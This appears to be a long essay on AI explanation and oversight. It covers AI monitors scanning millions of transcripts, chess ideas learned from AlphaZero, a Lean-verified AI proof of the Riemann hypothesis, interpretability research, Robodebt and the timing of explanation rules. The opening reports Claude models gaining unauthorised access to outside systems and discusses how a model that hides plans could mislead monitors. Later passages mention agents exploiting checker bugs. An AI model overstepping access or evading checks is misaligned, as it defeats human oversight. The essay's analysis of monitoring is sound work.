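People could not read everything that these models write, even if all of it were faithful. After some Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched its records for similar incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. A person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed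 almost 400 working years. AISI describes it as typical for one advanced model to monitor another's actions and reasoning.

The AI checker then becomes the main reader of the explanation. It can read far more than a person, and perhaps follow reasoning that no person could, but it still needs informative text, so a model that leaves its plans out of the text can mislead it as well as a person. Some people nonetheless see the checker's abilities as a reason to postpone explanation requirements.

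People also need to test the checker, usually on cases where they already know the answer. AISI did this with an AI monitor for cheating, comparing its verdicts with examples that people had found by hand. It treated the resulting counts as lower bounds because the monitor might have missed some cases. Anthropic's large search found all four incidents that the company already knew about and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but by the same formula that applies to clean test records, a checker that finds four out of four known cases could still miss up to 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53 per cent, of such cases. An earlier search by AI agents had overlooked the group of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

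Developers can plant more cases, as researchers do with hidden objectives, to test a checker hundreds of times. But planted cases cover only misconduct that somebody has imagined, and a capable model may be better at hiding something than the people who planted the examples. Judging the quality of work is even harder than detecting misconduct, as Baig and colleagues found when they asked models to compare safety research proposals.

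Using several checkers helps if they fail on different cases. Two checkers that each miss 10 per cent of problems will together miss 1 per cent if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent if they have the same blind spots. Models from one company, trained on similar data, are likely to share some blind spots. Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes a review by Claude of the report's misalignment assessment. This review may catch errors in the argument, but it can't count as independent evidence about Claude.

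People can verify a checker's alarm much more easily than its finding that nothing is wrong. An alarm can come with the exact passage in a transcript, which a person can read in minutes, much as people in the maze experiments could see a path running through a wall. When a checker finds nothing in nine million transcripts, there is no such passage to read, so anyone who relies on the result has to trust the checker's record on known cases or find some way to inspect the checker itself.

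## Explanations for learning from systems stronger than people

Chess programs play better than grandmasters, so a grandmaster doesn't need to oversee one. But players can't consult a program during a tournament game, so the grandmaster wants to learn from it beforehand. Selvaraju and colleagues called this machine teaching and placed it in the last of their three stages. An explanation serves this purpose if it helps people do better on new problems by themselves, which finding it convincing doesn't guarantee.

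### Finding chess ideas that people lack

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, became far stronger than any person by training only on games against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) nevertheless found many human chess concepts in its neural network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lack, and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

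AlphaZero's network judges positions and proposes moves, and a search then tries out many continuations before the program chooses one. For each position the network computes a list of activations, z. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a vector v of the same length, and that the product v·z is higher when the concept is more strongly present. To find such vectors, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with a worse one it had considered, and solved

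minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t up to T.

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the chosen and rejected continuations, respectively, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. Keeping this sum small leaves most entries at zero, so the vector picks out only a few features.

Suppose each position had only two activations. Over two successive moves, the chosen continuation gives (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and the rejected one gives (1, 1) and then (2, 3). The vector (1, 0) meets the conditions, because 3 ≥ 1 and 4 ≥ 2, but (0, 1) fails on the second move, where it gives 2 for the chosen continuation and 3 for the rejected one. A vector of zeros would also meet the conditions, so the search has to exclude it. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

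They used positions in which AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training. But many of the vectors still represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To remove them, the researchers first tested whether another program could learn each concept. They used an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in less than a fifth of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

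The researchers then tested whether each remaining concept was new to people. They extracted the main patterns in the network's activations, once from AlphaZero's games and once from grandmasters' games, and measured how accurately they could rebuild the concept's vector from each set:

novelty = (error using patterns from human games) − (error using patterns from AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this number was positive however many patterns they used, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both steps. A positive score doesn't prove that nobody has had the idea before, and the researchers say the concepts often combine known elements in unusual ways.

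### What four grandmasters learned

The learners were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

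| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to the square e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad exchange (9 points for 6), and still come out better. Without the pawn on h6, White would be losing. The grandmaster's score on puzzles for this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

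All four players improved, but the study is small. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Each concept had only four puzzles, so an easier second set could explain some of the gains, even though the researchers assigned the puzzles at random. The paper describes no control group of grandmasters who spent the same time on other difficult puzzles, so the players may have learned only to look for strange moves. The researchers raise this possibility but think players this strong are less susceptible to it. For the student program, they did include such a comparison by also training it on random positions.

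Other features of the study could have hidden some learning. The players had a fixed amount of study time and couldn't play against AlphaZero to find out why their own moves were worse. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They measured agreement with AlphaZero on puzzles, not the players' performance in later games.

### A proof without a paper

In mathematics, an AI system has recently produced a major result before anyone could learn much from it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function,

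ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

For s = 2, this sum is π²/6, or about 1.645. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, where it equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other points have a real part of exactly 1/2. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that this gives the best possible bound on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

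Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but no paper. He first said a written version would be over 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

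### How the Lean community certified it

Within a day, Lean developers and users had certified that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks, which the table lists as questions.

| Question | How the community answered it | Must a person read the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement say what the Riemann hypothesis says? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement | Yes |
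| Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof | No |
| Does the code prove that statement and not a different one? | Two programs compared the theorem with the vetted statement | No |
| Is every step of the proof valid? | Several proof checkers went through the exported proof | No |

A Lean statement can easily differ from what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. A version about "natural numbers" looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of that version would compile. A statement that is accidentally easier than the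 intended one is more dangerous, because a proof of it could pass every automatic check. The code can also leave out the paper's main theorem, as it does for about 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, though OpenAI never claimed otherwise.

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because its statement takes only a few lines and was already in Mathlib, a library of mathematics that experts have checked. Other theorems need far more reading. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, a family of 26 exceptional cases. How much people must read therefore depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not the length of the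 proof.

People also have to trust the programs that check the steps. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in these programs, and Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that some people worried an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. One response was con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude also proved that con-leche's method cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is consistent. The software that runs con-leche could still have bugs, so Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language.

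Claude wrote the checker con-leche and helped to find the Riemann proof, so con-leche's acceptance of the proof would be weak evidence on its own. But Lean's official checker had verified the argument for con-leche's reliability, and checkers written by other people also accepted the proof. One of them, nanoda, took about 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026); con-leche took just over three. Together, these checks are much stronger evidence than a record of accurate answers because they cover every step of the proof, not just a sample.

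### Making the result readable

The checks showed that the theorem was true, but not why it was true. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten version of the proof in about 300,000 lines and a compact one in about 76,000. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact version proves exactly the same theorems as the original and passed six checkers.

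Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, also directed Claude and two other AI systems in writing a 265-page guide to the proof. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other statements in conventional mathematical language, but proves none of them outright. It is unfinished, and readers still have to rely on the Lean code for much of the argument. McBurnett lists other attempts, including a 73-page account that specifies which steps it takes on trust and an interactive map that links parts of the proof to lines of code. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne speak about the proof.

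Explanation came faster in two recent cases from computer science. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the problem's size. The refutation also came with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). One reason may be that a single faster algorithm is enough to refute the hypothesis, so researchers had a specific algorithm to study and simplify.

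In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects all the points of a network. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) reports that the main ideas came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers described their part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying those ideas. They did this before publishing, so readers received the result and its explanation together.

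### Whether a proof must give understanding

Philosophers and mathematicians disagree about what the Riemann proof has achieved. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be intelligible, so that mathematicians can share it and gain insight from it. For most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the main ideas that make it true. A proof also let other mathematicians see that the theorem held without having to trust anyone. De Toffoli and Duede admit that human proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, but mathematicians can discuss these proofs, find the gaps and build on the ideas.

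Anyone with a powerful enough computer can rerun the Lean checks, so people don't have to take the Lean community's word for the result. They still have to trust the software, and a successful run doesn't explain why the zeros lie where they do. De Toffoli and Duede are right that the proof does not yet do everything mathematicians want from one, but a certified theorem may still be valuable in the meantime.

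Readable arguments can also be wrong. On the same day as Alpöge's release, another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, published a readable 940-page proof written without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the argument depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself, so it didn't prove the theorem.

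Other mathematicians accept that a result is true once it has been certified, and let the explanation come later. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao called for less emphasis on being the first to prove something and more on what he calls proof digestion, which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing results. He thinks the most valuable part is when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". The Lean and Mathlib communities likewise hoped that others would explain the new ideas in Alpöge's proof.

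Certification can make this later work easier. Once a computer has accepted a proof, people can shorten or rearrange it and use the computer to check whether it is still valid. Mathematicians worked this way before AI systems could prove major theorems. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, recounts how a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified a difficult proof by Peter Scholze without fully understanding it. Scholze described Lean as an assistant for getting through the "thick jungle" of the proof.

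The plan to explain results later works only if somebody explains them. Several groups were working on the most famous problem in mathematics within days, but most of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October will attract far fewer readers. Even an expert may need weeks to digest an important result, as Dana Moshkovitz did with the proof about the Unique Games Conjecture. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn against rushing to translate the whole subject into Lean, because they think haste is more likely to do lasting damage than merely to waste resources. Tao expects proofs to become abundant while journals and prizes still assume they are scarce. If mathematicians continue to earn credit mainly for new theorems, few will have a reason to explain theorems proved by machines.

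### Who writes the explanation

AI systems, directed by people, have written much of the explanation so far. According to Anthropic, after Claude obtained an earlier result about the zeta function in August, its output included an offer to write the paper and a recommendation that a human number theorist check the findings. At Casey Dunn's request, Claude Fable 5.2 wrote *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026), an interactive website for readers without mathematical training.

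Tao calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because AI tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. Chess players have long had a similar problem. In an interview for The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2022), the grandmaster Matthew Sadler said that a program that explains positions in words gives one very good insight among about fifty irrelevant ones. He prefers to let chess programs play many games from the same position and then work out what those games have in common. At world championships, the players' assistants, called seconds, turn a program's analysis into advice that a person can remember and use.

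The right explanation also depends on the learner. Sadler notes that very weak players need only a tool that flags obvious blunders, but top players rarely make them. Schut and colleagues taught by example because grandmasters can pick up an idea from a few well-chosen positions. The researchers say other players may need different teaching.

Someone learning from a system doesn't always need a faithful account of how it reached its answer. If a mathematician finds a simpler, completely different proof, readers may learn more from it than from the steps Claude took. But the simpler proof has to be correct, and Lean checks the formal code, not the prose explanation. An AI system could write a fluent passage that misdescribes a step, and a reader who can't follow the code wouldn't notice. Linking each passage to the relevant lines of code makes such errors easier to find. The grandmaster study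 also suggests a way to test whether a guide teaches anything. The guide's writers could give readers related problems before and after they read it, and count how many they solve by themselves.

### Knowledge that may be too complex to teach

Part of a machine's advantage may come from calculation rather than from ideas a person could adopt. The chess program Stockfish searches millions of positions, which corrects the mistakes its network makes when judging a single position. Sadler thinks this search is far too deep to explain. He sees more to learn from Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, which he estimates plays at the level of a strong international master without looking ahead at all. People can look only a few moves ahead but are good at recognising patterns, so a program's judgement of a position is more useful to them than its search.

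Some of those patterns may still be hard to express in human terms. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers that account for its superior play. People can still learn some of what such layers contain. Schut and colleagues took their concepts from late layers of AlphaZero, and the grandmasters improved on most of them. But they kept only concepts that another program could learn from a small set of examples, so their results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable.

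A proof's length is a poor guide to whether people can understand it. The compact version of the Riemann proof appeared five days after the original and is more than 200 times shorter. Alpöge had guessed that most of the original was unnecessary. But the readable version is about four times as long as the compact one, because the shortest argument a computer can check is not the easiest for a person to follow. Nobody yet knows whether the central ideas will fit into an argument that a number theorist can hold in mind.

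### Using results without understanding them

Chess players have to play without the program, so they clearly lose something if they don't learn its ideas. Mathematicians can keep using AI systems while they work, so the loss is harder to see. A theorem is also unusually safe to use without understanding why it is true, because its statement lists all the conditions under which it holds. Medical predictions, such as the asthma rule in the pneumonia project, don't come with a list like this.

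Lack of understanding hasn't stopped further results either. McBurnett reports that within ten days Axiom had extended Alpöge's method to similar hypotheses for whole families of number systems, although the extension still depends on three published theorems. If AI systems do most of this work, mathematics could advance quickly while few people know which ideas were crucial. People would then find it harder to judge which questions are worth asking next, or to notice when a subject needs better definitions. Alpöge sees the difficulty of the proof as a sign that mathematicians still lack the right concepts.

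People who absorb a system's ideas can sometimes use them in new ways. Magnus Carlsen's second, Peter Heine Nielsen, told Sadler that the team had come up with an idea by thinking about what AlphaZero tended to play and guessing what else it might play. Sadler had studied AlphaZero's games for a book and had never seen the program use that idea.

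## Whether explanation requirements should wait for more capable systems

An explanation requirement is a rule that lets an organisation use an AI system only if it can explain the system's outputs or decisions. People disagree about when such rules should start. Lawmakers could let organisations rely on test results for now and require explanations later, when both the systems and the methods for explaining them are better. Mathematicians can similarly use a certified theorem while they wait for somebody to explain it.

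### The case for waiting

Improving a system that makes many mistakes is more important than explaining it. If a bank's model refuses one good borrower in four, a better model would help those borrowers more than a careful explanation of the current one. Selvaraju and colleagues' three-stage proposal could support this argument, because under it only researchers need explanations of weak systems. They draw no conclusion about regulation.

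Explanations can also do harm if the methods behind them are poor. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argued that existing methods were unlikely to give health workers good reason to trust a system, show them how it decides, or reduce bias, at least for decisions about individual patients. Doctors who see a heat map on a chest X-ray, for example, tend to assume that the system found what they would have looked for in the highlighted area. The paper recommends thorough validation instead and warns against making explainability a condition for clinical use.

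Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) came to a similar conclusion in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. Many of the AI medical devices that US regulators have cleared use opaque models. They point out that requiring explanations of such models now means using post-hoc methods. They call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better (quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*). Early rules could also entrench these methods. Once manufacturers have designed products around an accepted kind of heat map, and inspectors have learned to look for it, neither group has much reason to change to something better.

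Explanations might also become easier to produce over time. Chris Olah, who has spent years studying the insides of neural networks, has suggested that stronger models may contain clearer concepts. Evan Hubinger, who reported this view in 2019, added that people with help from AI might understand models that are too complex for people alone. If they are right, a rule that starts today would require explanations while they are unusually hard to give.

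None of these writers makes the full case that explanation requirements should wait for more capable systems. Ghassemi and Babic object to current explanation methods, so a better method could resolve their objections even if medical AI never improved. Olah and Hubinger were discussing research, not regulation. Waiting for more capable systems, rather than for better methods, makes sense only if such systems are easier to explain because they are more capable, or if they supply the tools for explaining AI systems.

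### Olah's curve

Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes how Olah expects interpretability to change as models become stronger. Simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand because anyone can read their weights. Somewhat stronger models are harder because, Olah thinks, they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. As capacity grows further, the concepts become crisper. For example, Olah found the image network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected models to keep getting easier to interpret until roughly human-level performance, after which their concepts would remain crisp but become increasingly alien to people.

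Olah confirmed in a comment on Hubinger's post that this was a fairly accurate account of his views. Another reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, would be on the curve. Olah could only speculate, but he hoped people could still understand its concepts with effort. Further along the curve, he expected concepts to be extremely useful to anyone who learned them but increasingly hard to grasp. The later study in which four grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's chess ideas is at least consistent with this, though its researchers had picked the ideas that were easiest to teach.

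Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post, found the evidence for the curve weak. Image networks seemed to use concepts close to human ones, but researchers did not know how the networks constructed them. When researchers search widely enough for the image that most excites a particular neuron, they get bizarre, unrecognizable pictures. A model's concepts might also be simple but hard to find. Filan points out that people easily understand one another's concepts, yet neuroscientists cannot recover those concepts in detail from the wiring of a brain.

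Even if Olah is right, the curve is a poor argument for a long delay. It puts the best time for explanation at around human-level performance, so regulators who waited for systems far stronger than people would begin when explanation was getting harder again. There would also be no single right moment, because a model's capability relative to people varies from task to task. Hubinger's post also recommends auditing systems throughout their development instead of waiting until just before release.

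### Whether larger models are easier to interpret

Most of the recent evidence compares small models with larger ones, which is not quite what Olah's curve describes. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, studied 11 image models with between 7 million and 303 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They compared heat maps from five explanation methods with the regions that people had marked as relevant, such as the infected part of a lung. In most comparisons, the larger models' heat maps matched these regions no better. Some models predicted well even though their heat maps hardly overlapped the marked regions. But a mismatch is hard to interpret, because the heat map may be wrong or the model may have relied on something else in the image.

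*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives three reasons to expect larger language models to be harder to analyse. They have more parts that can interact, they may pack more concepts into the same activations, and each word they produce may depend on more of their parts. The paper presents the second reason as a hypothesis, and little research has tested any of the three directly.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, ran one such test on six language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The test counted how many attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, had to be switched off before a model lost 80 per cent of its ability at a small task. A low count means the ability is concentrated in a few heads and is easier to study. For continuing a repeated sequence, the count was 22 in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and 28 in one with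 6.9 billion. In the Qwen2.5 family, it was 2 in the smallest model and 6 in each of the two larger ones.

On this task, the ability was somewhat harder to locate in the larger models within each family, but the difference between the families was much greater. Venkatesh attributes this gap to a design in which several of Qwen's heads share part of their calculations. The two families also had different training data, so the design may not be the whole reason. Finding where a calculation happens is also only the first step in understanding it.

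The most encouraging result comes from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models. The researchers labelled training text with more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand, and added a module that makes part of each prediction pass through these concepts, so that anyone can see how much each concept contributed to a word. Over a thousandfold range of computing power, the larger models did better on the researchers' measures of interpretability, while the loss in performance stayed small and did not grow. Their 8-billion-parameter model came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

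The measures are the company's own, the rest of each prediction passes through a channel with no human labels, and the model is far smaller than the leading ones. But the result offers little support for waiting, because the improvement depended on training for interpretability from the beginning. Developers can choose to do that now, and a requirement would give them a reason to.

None of these experiments compares models below and above human level at the same task. The later part of Olah's curve, which matters most for very capable systems, is therefore almost untested.

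### AI systems that explain other AI systems

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to explain parts of other models. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure. One language model reads passages in which a feature, a recurring pattern in the studied model's activations, is strongly active, and writes a description of what they have in common, such as "words about sailing". Another language model uses the description to predict how the feature will behave on other passages. The accuracy of these predictions is the description's score. OpenAI introduced the method using GPT-4, and the research group EleutherAI later made it about 150 times cheaper.

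A high score doesn't necessarily mean the description is good. In one version of the test, the scoring model is given passages with some words marked and classifies whether the marked words fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for such descriptions. The software that prepared the tests had marked an average of 3.6 words in passages where the feature was inactive, but only 1.9 where it was active. Chen wrote a rule that ignored the description and only counted marked words. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that used the descriptions and 0.5 for guessing.

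Chen had given this rule the number of marks to expect in the inactive passages. A version without that number still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, against 0.844 for the language models. Chen does not show that the language models used the shortcut, or that published rankings based on these scores are wrong. On passages prepared without the shortcut, a scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the features' real activity with the right descriptions, and 0.013 with mismatched ones. The descriptions therefore contain information, but the headline scores don't reliably measure how much.

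van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that the scores also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. They varied the collection of texts, the random sample of passages, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording. Together these choices changed the scores more than the differences between the methods that such scores are supposed to compare. In one test on a small model, the random sample accounted for 59 per cent of the variation and the method for less than 7 per cent. The ten best-scoring features in one sample often had no more in common with the ten best in another than chance would produce. Rewording the descriptions made little difference on two of the four tests, which suggests that those two at least respond to meaning.

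Newer tools answer questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reported that its tool matched or beat earlier ones at auditing models. But in the 2026 experiment on odd responses to real prompts, also led by Karvonen, such tools helped an AI investigator no more than reading the transcript did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internals, cites that result and treats the lack of clear gains as an open problem.

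When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained Claude models to describe activations, further training made the descriptions more informative, but the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat. Anthropic also notes that each activation takes hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) to describe, which makes it impractical to describe every one in a long transcript. At 300 tokens per description, describing one activation for each token of a 100,000-token transcript would take 30 million tokens.

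More capable explainers may well overcome these problems, and AI has improved quickly at other research tasks. But a law that takes effect "when automated explanations are good enough" needs a reliable way to measure whether they are. If lawmakers had used Neuronpedia's test, a rule that counts marks could have brought the law into effect.

### Robodebt

The argument for improving weak systems before explaining them assumes that organisations won't use those systems in the meantime. The Australian government used one from 2015 to 2019 in Robodebt, a scheme to reclaim supposed welfare overpayments. A Royal Commission reported on the scheme in July 2023.

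Robodebt took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. Entitlement depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so the method gave wrong results for people with irregular work. Suppose a student earned $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the $26,000 total gives $1,000 every fortnight, so the scheme would count $13,000 as unreported income during the time on benefits.

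People can understand this mistake without an interpretability method. If a letter had said "we divided your yearly income by 26", the student could have seen at once what was wrong. Instead, people had to disprove their debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In 2021, a federal judge approving a settlement put the unlawfully claimed debts at about A$1.76 billion, affecting some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

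Robodebt did harm by applying a bad rule to a huge number of people and making them prove it wrong. Neither the harm nor people's need for reasons depended on the system being capable or opaque. A law that required explanations only from highly capable AI would have exempted Robodebt, because it relied on a calculation as simple as dividing income by 26.

But explanations alone might not have stopped the scheme, because people inside the government already understood the problem. The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way had no basis in existing law. Tribunal members later ruled against it in individual cases, but the tribunal did not publish those rulings, and the government neither appealed nor changed course. An explanation helps only if somebody with the power to change a decision has to respond to it.

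### What happens during the delay

Explanation methods take years to develop. Researchers began using language models to explain other models in 2023, and they are still working out how to score the results. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow, and Amodei has argued that interpretability has to mature before very powerful systems arrive. If a dependable method takes five years to develop and the systems that need it arrive in three, starting now would deliver the method two years late, and waiting for the systems to arrive would deliver it five years late.

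Rules can speed up research on explanation. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons why this research revived around 2016. Deep-learning researchers needed to understand their own networks, companies needed explanations for safety-critical systems, and the European Union had adopted the GDPR. The revival also gives some support to the case for waiting, because many of the methods that followed were the post-hoc ones that Ghassemi and Babic criticise.

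Lawmakers can reduce the risk of locking in poor methods by specifying what an explanation must achieve but not how to produce it. American credit law, for example, requires lenders to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, although they can choose whichever accurate explanation is most convenient.

Delay can also make bad practices harder to change. If a bank builds its lending around an opaque model and lets its experienced loan officers go, complying with an explanation requirement will cost it far more than it would have when the bank chose the model, which will give the bank a good argument for another delay.

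### When a requirement pays for itself

Beaudouin and colleagues hold that explanations are socially useful only if their total benefits exceed their costs. They identify seven kinds of cost, and mention in particular the creation and storage of records of each decision. A simple calculation shows how this comparison can change as systems improve. Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong, L the loss from each wrong decision, s the share of errors that the explanation requirement prevents, and c its cost per decision. The requirement pays for itself if

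s × e × L > c.

All the numbers in the table are invented, with losses and costs in dollars and c = 1 throughout.

| Situation | s | e | L | Benefit per decision | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system | 0.2 | 10% | 100 | 2 | Yes |
| Stronger system, same work | 0.2 | 1% | 100 | 0.2 | No |
| Stronger system, riskier work | 0.2 | 1% | 5,000 | 10 | Yes |
| Stronger system, riskier work, poor explanations | 0.01 | 1% | 5,000 | 0.5 | No |

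If a weak system and a more capable one do the same work, requiring explanations is more useful for the weak system, which is the opposite of what the argument for waiting implies. When the error rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent, the benefit falls to a tenth. But organisations rarely keep a better system on the same work. If they trust it with decisions where a mistake costs $5,000 instead of $100, the benefit is five times what it was for the weak system. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the requirement breaks even when a mistake costs $500.

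The last row represents the worry about poor methods. Ghassemi and Babic in effect argue that s is close to zero for current medical explanations. It could be negative if explanations lead people to accept more wrong advice than they help people reject. Better methods would raise s, but a delay raises it only if somebody develops those methods in the meantime.

The cost can also fall if the bank explains a decision only when somebody asks. If one person in 20 asks and each explanation still costs $1, the average cost is 5 cents per decision. The requirement could then pay for itself even in the second row, where the full benefit is 20 cents, as long as the people who ask would get more than a quarter of that benefit. People who know they have suffered a mistake are probably more likely to ask, but some of those with the most to gain may not know they can.

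The calculation leaves out explanations that people have a right to. If Vredenburgh is correct that people need explanations in order to represent their own interests within institutions, a bank can't justify withholding one on the grounds that it costs $1 and saves only 20 cents. An average loss is also a poor summary when a system could cause a rare catastrophe, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely the catastrophe is or how much it would cost.

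### Requirements in stages

Lawmakers could make each explanation duty depend on the system or its use, rather than start all the duties on one date. The most familiar approach is to base duties on the stakes. Beaudouin and colleagues first consider the recipient, the setting, the possible harm and the law, then the available technical methods, and only then choose the kind of explanation. The EU's AI Act also sorts systems largely by use and risk, although lawmakers have postponed its main duties for high-risk systems. A duty based on stakes would have covered Robodebt from the start. The main difficulty is that somebody has to foresee the harm, including small losses that can add up when a system makes millions of decisions.

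Explanation requirements can also be based on the purpose of the explanation. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) distinguishes explanations that come from the decision process itself from separate accounts written afterwards. It also separates explanations that cover only how the system used the facts of a case from those that also cover how it learned to use them that way. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, investigators want the fuller explanation because it may reveal where else the system would make the same mistake.

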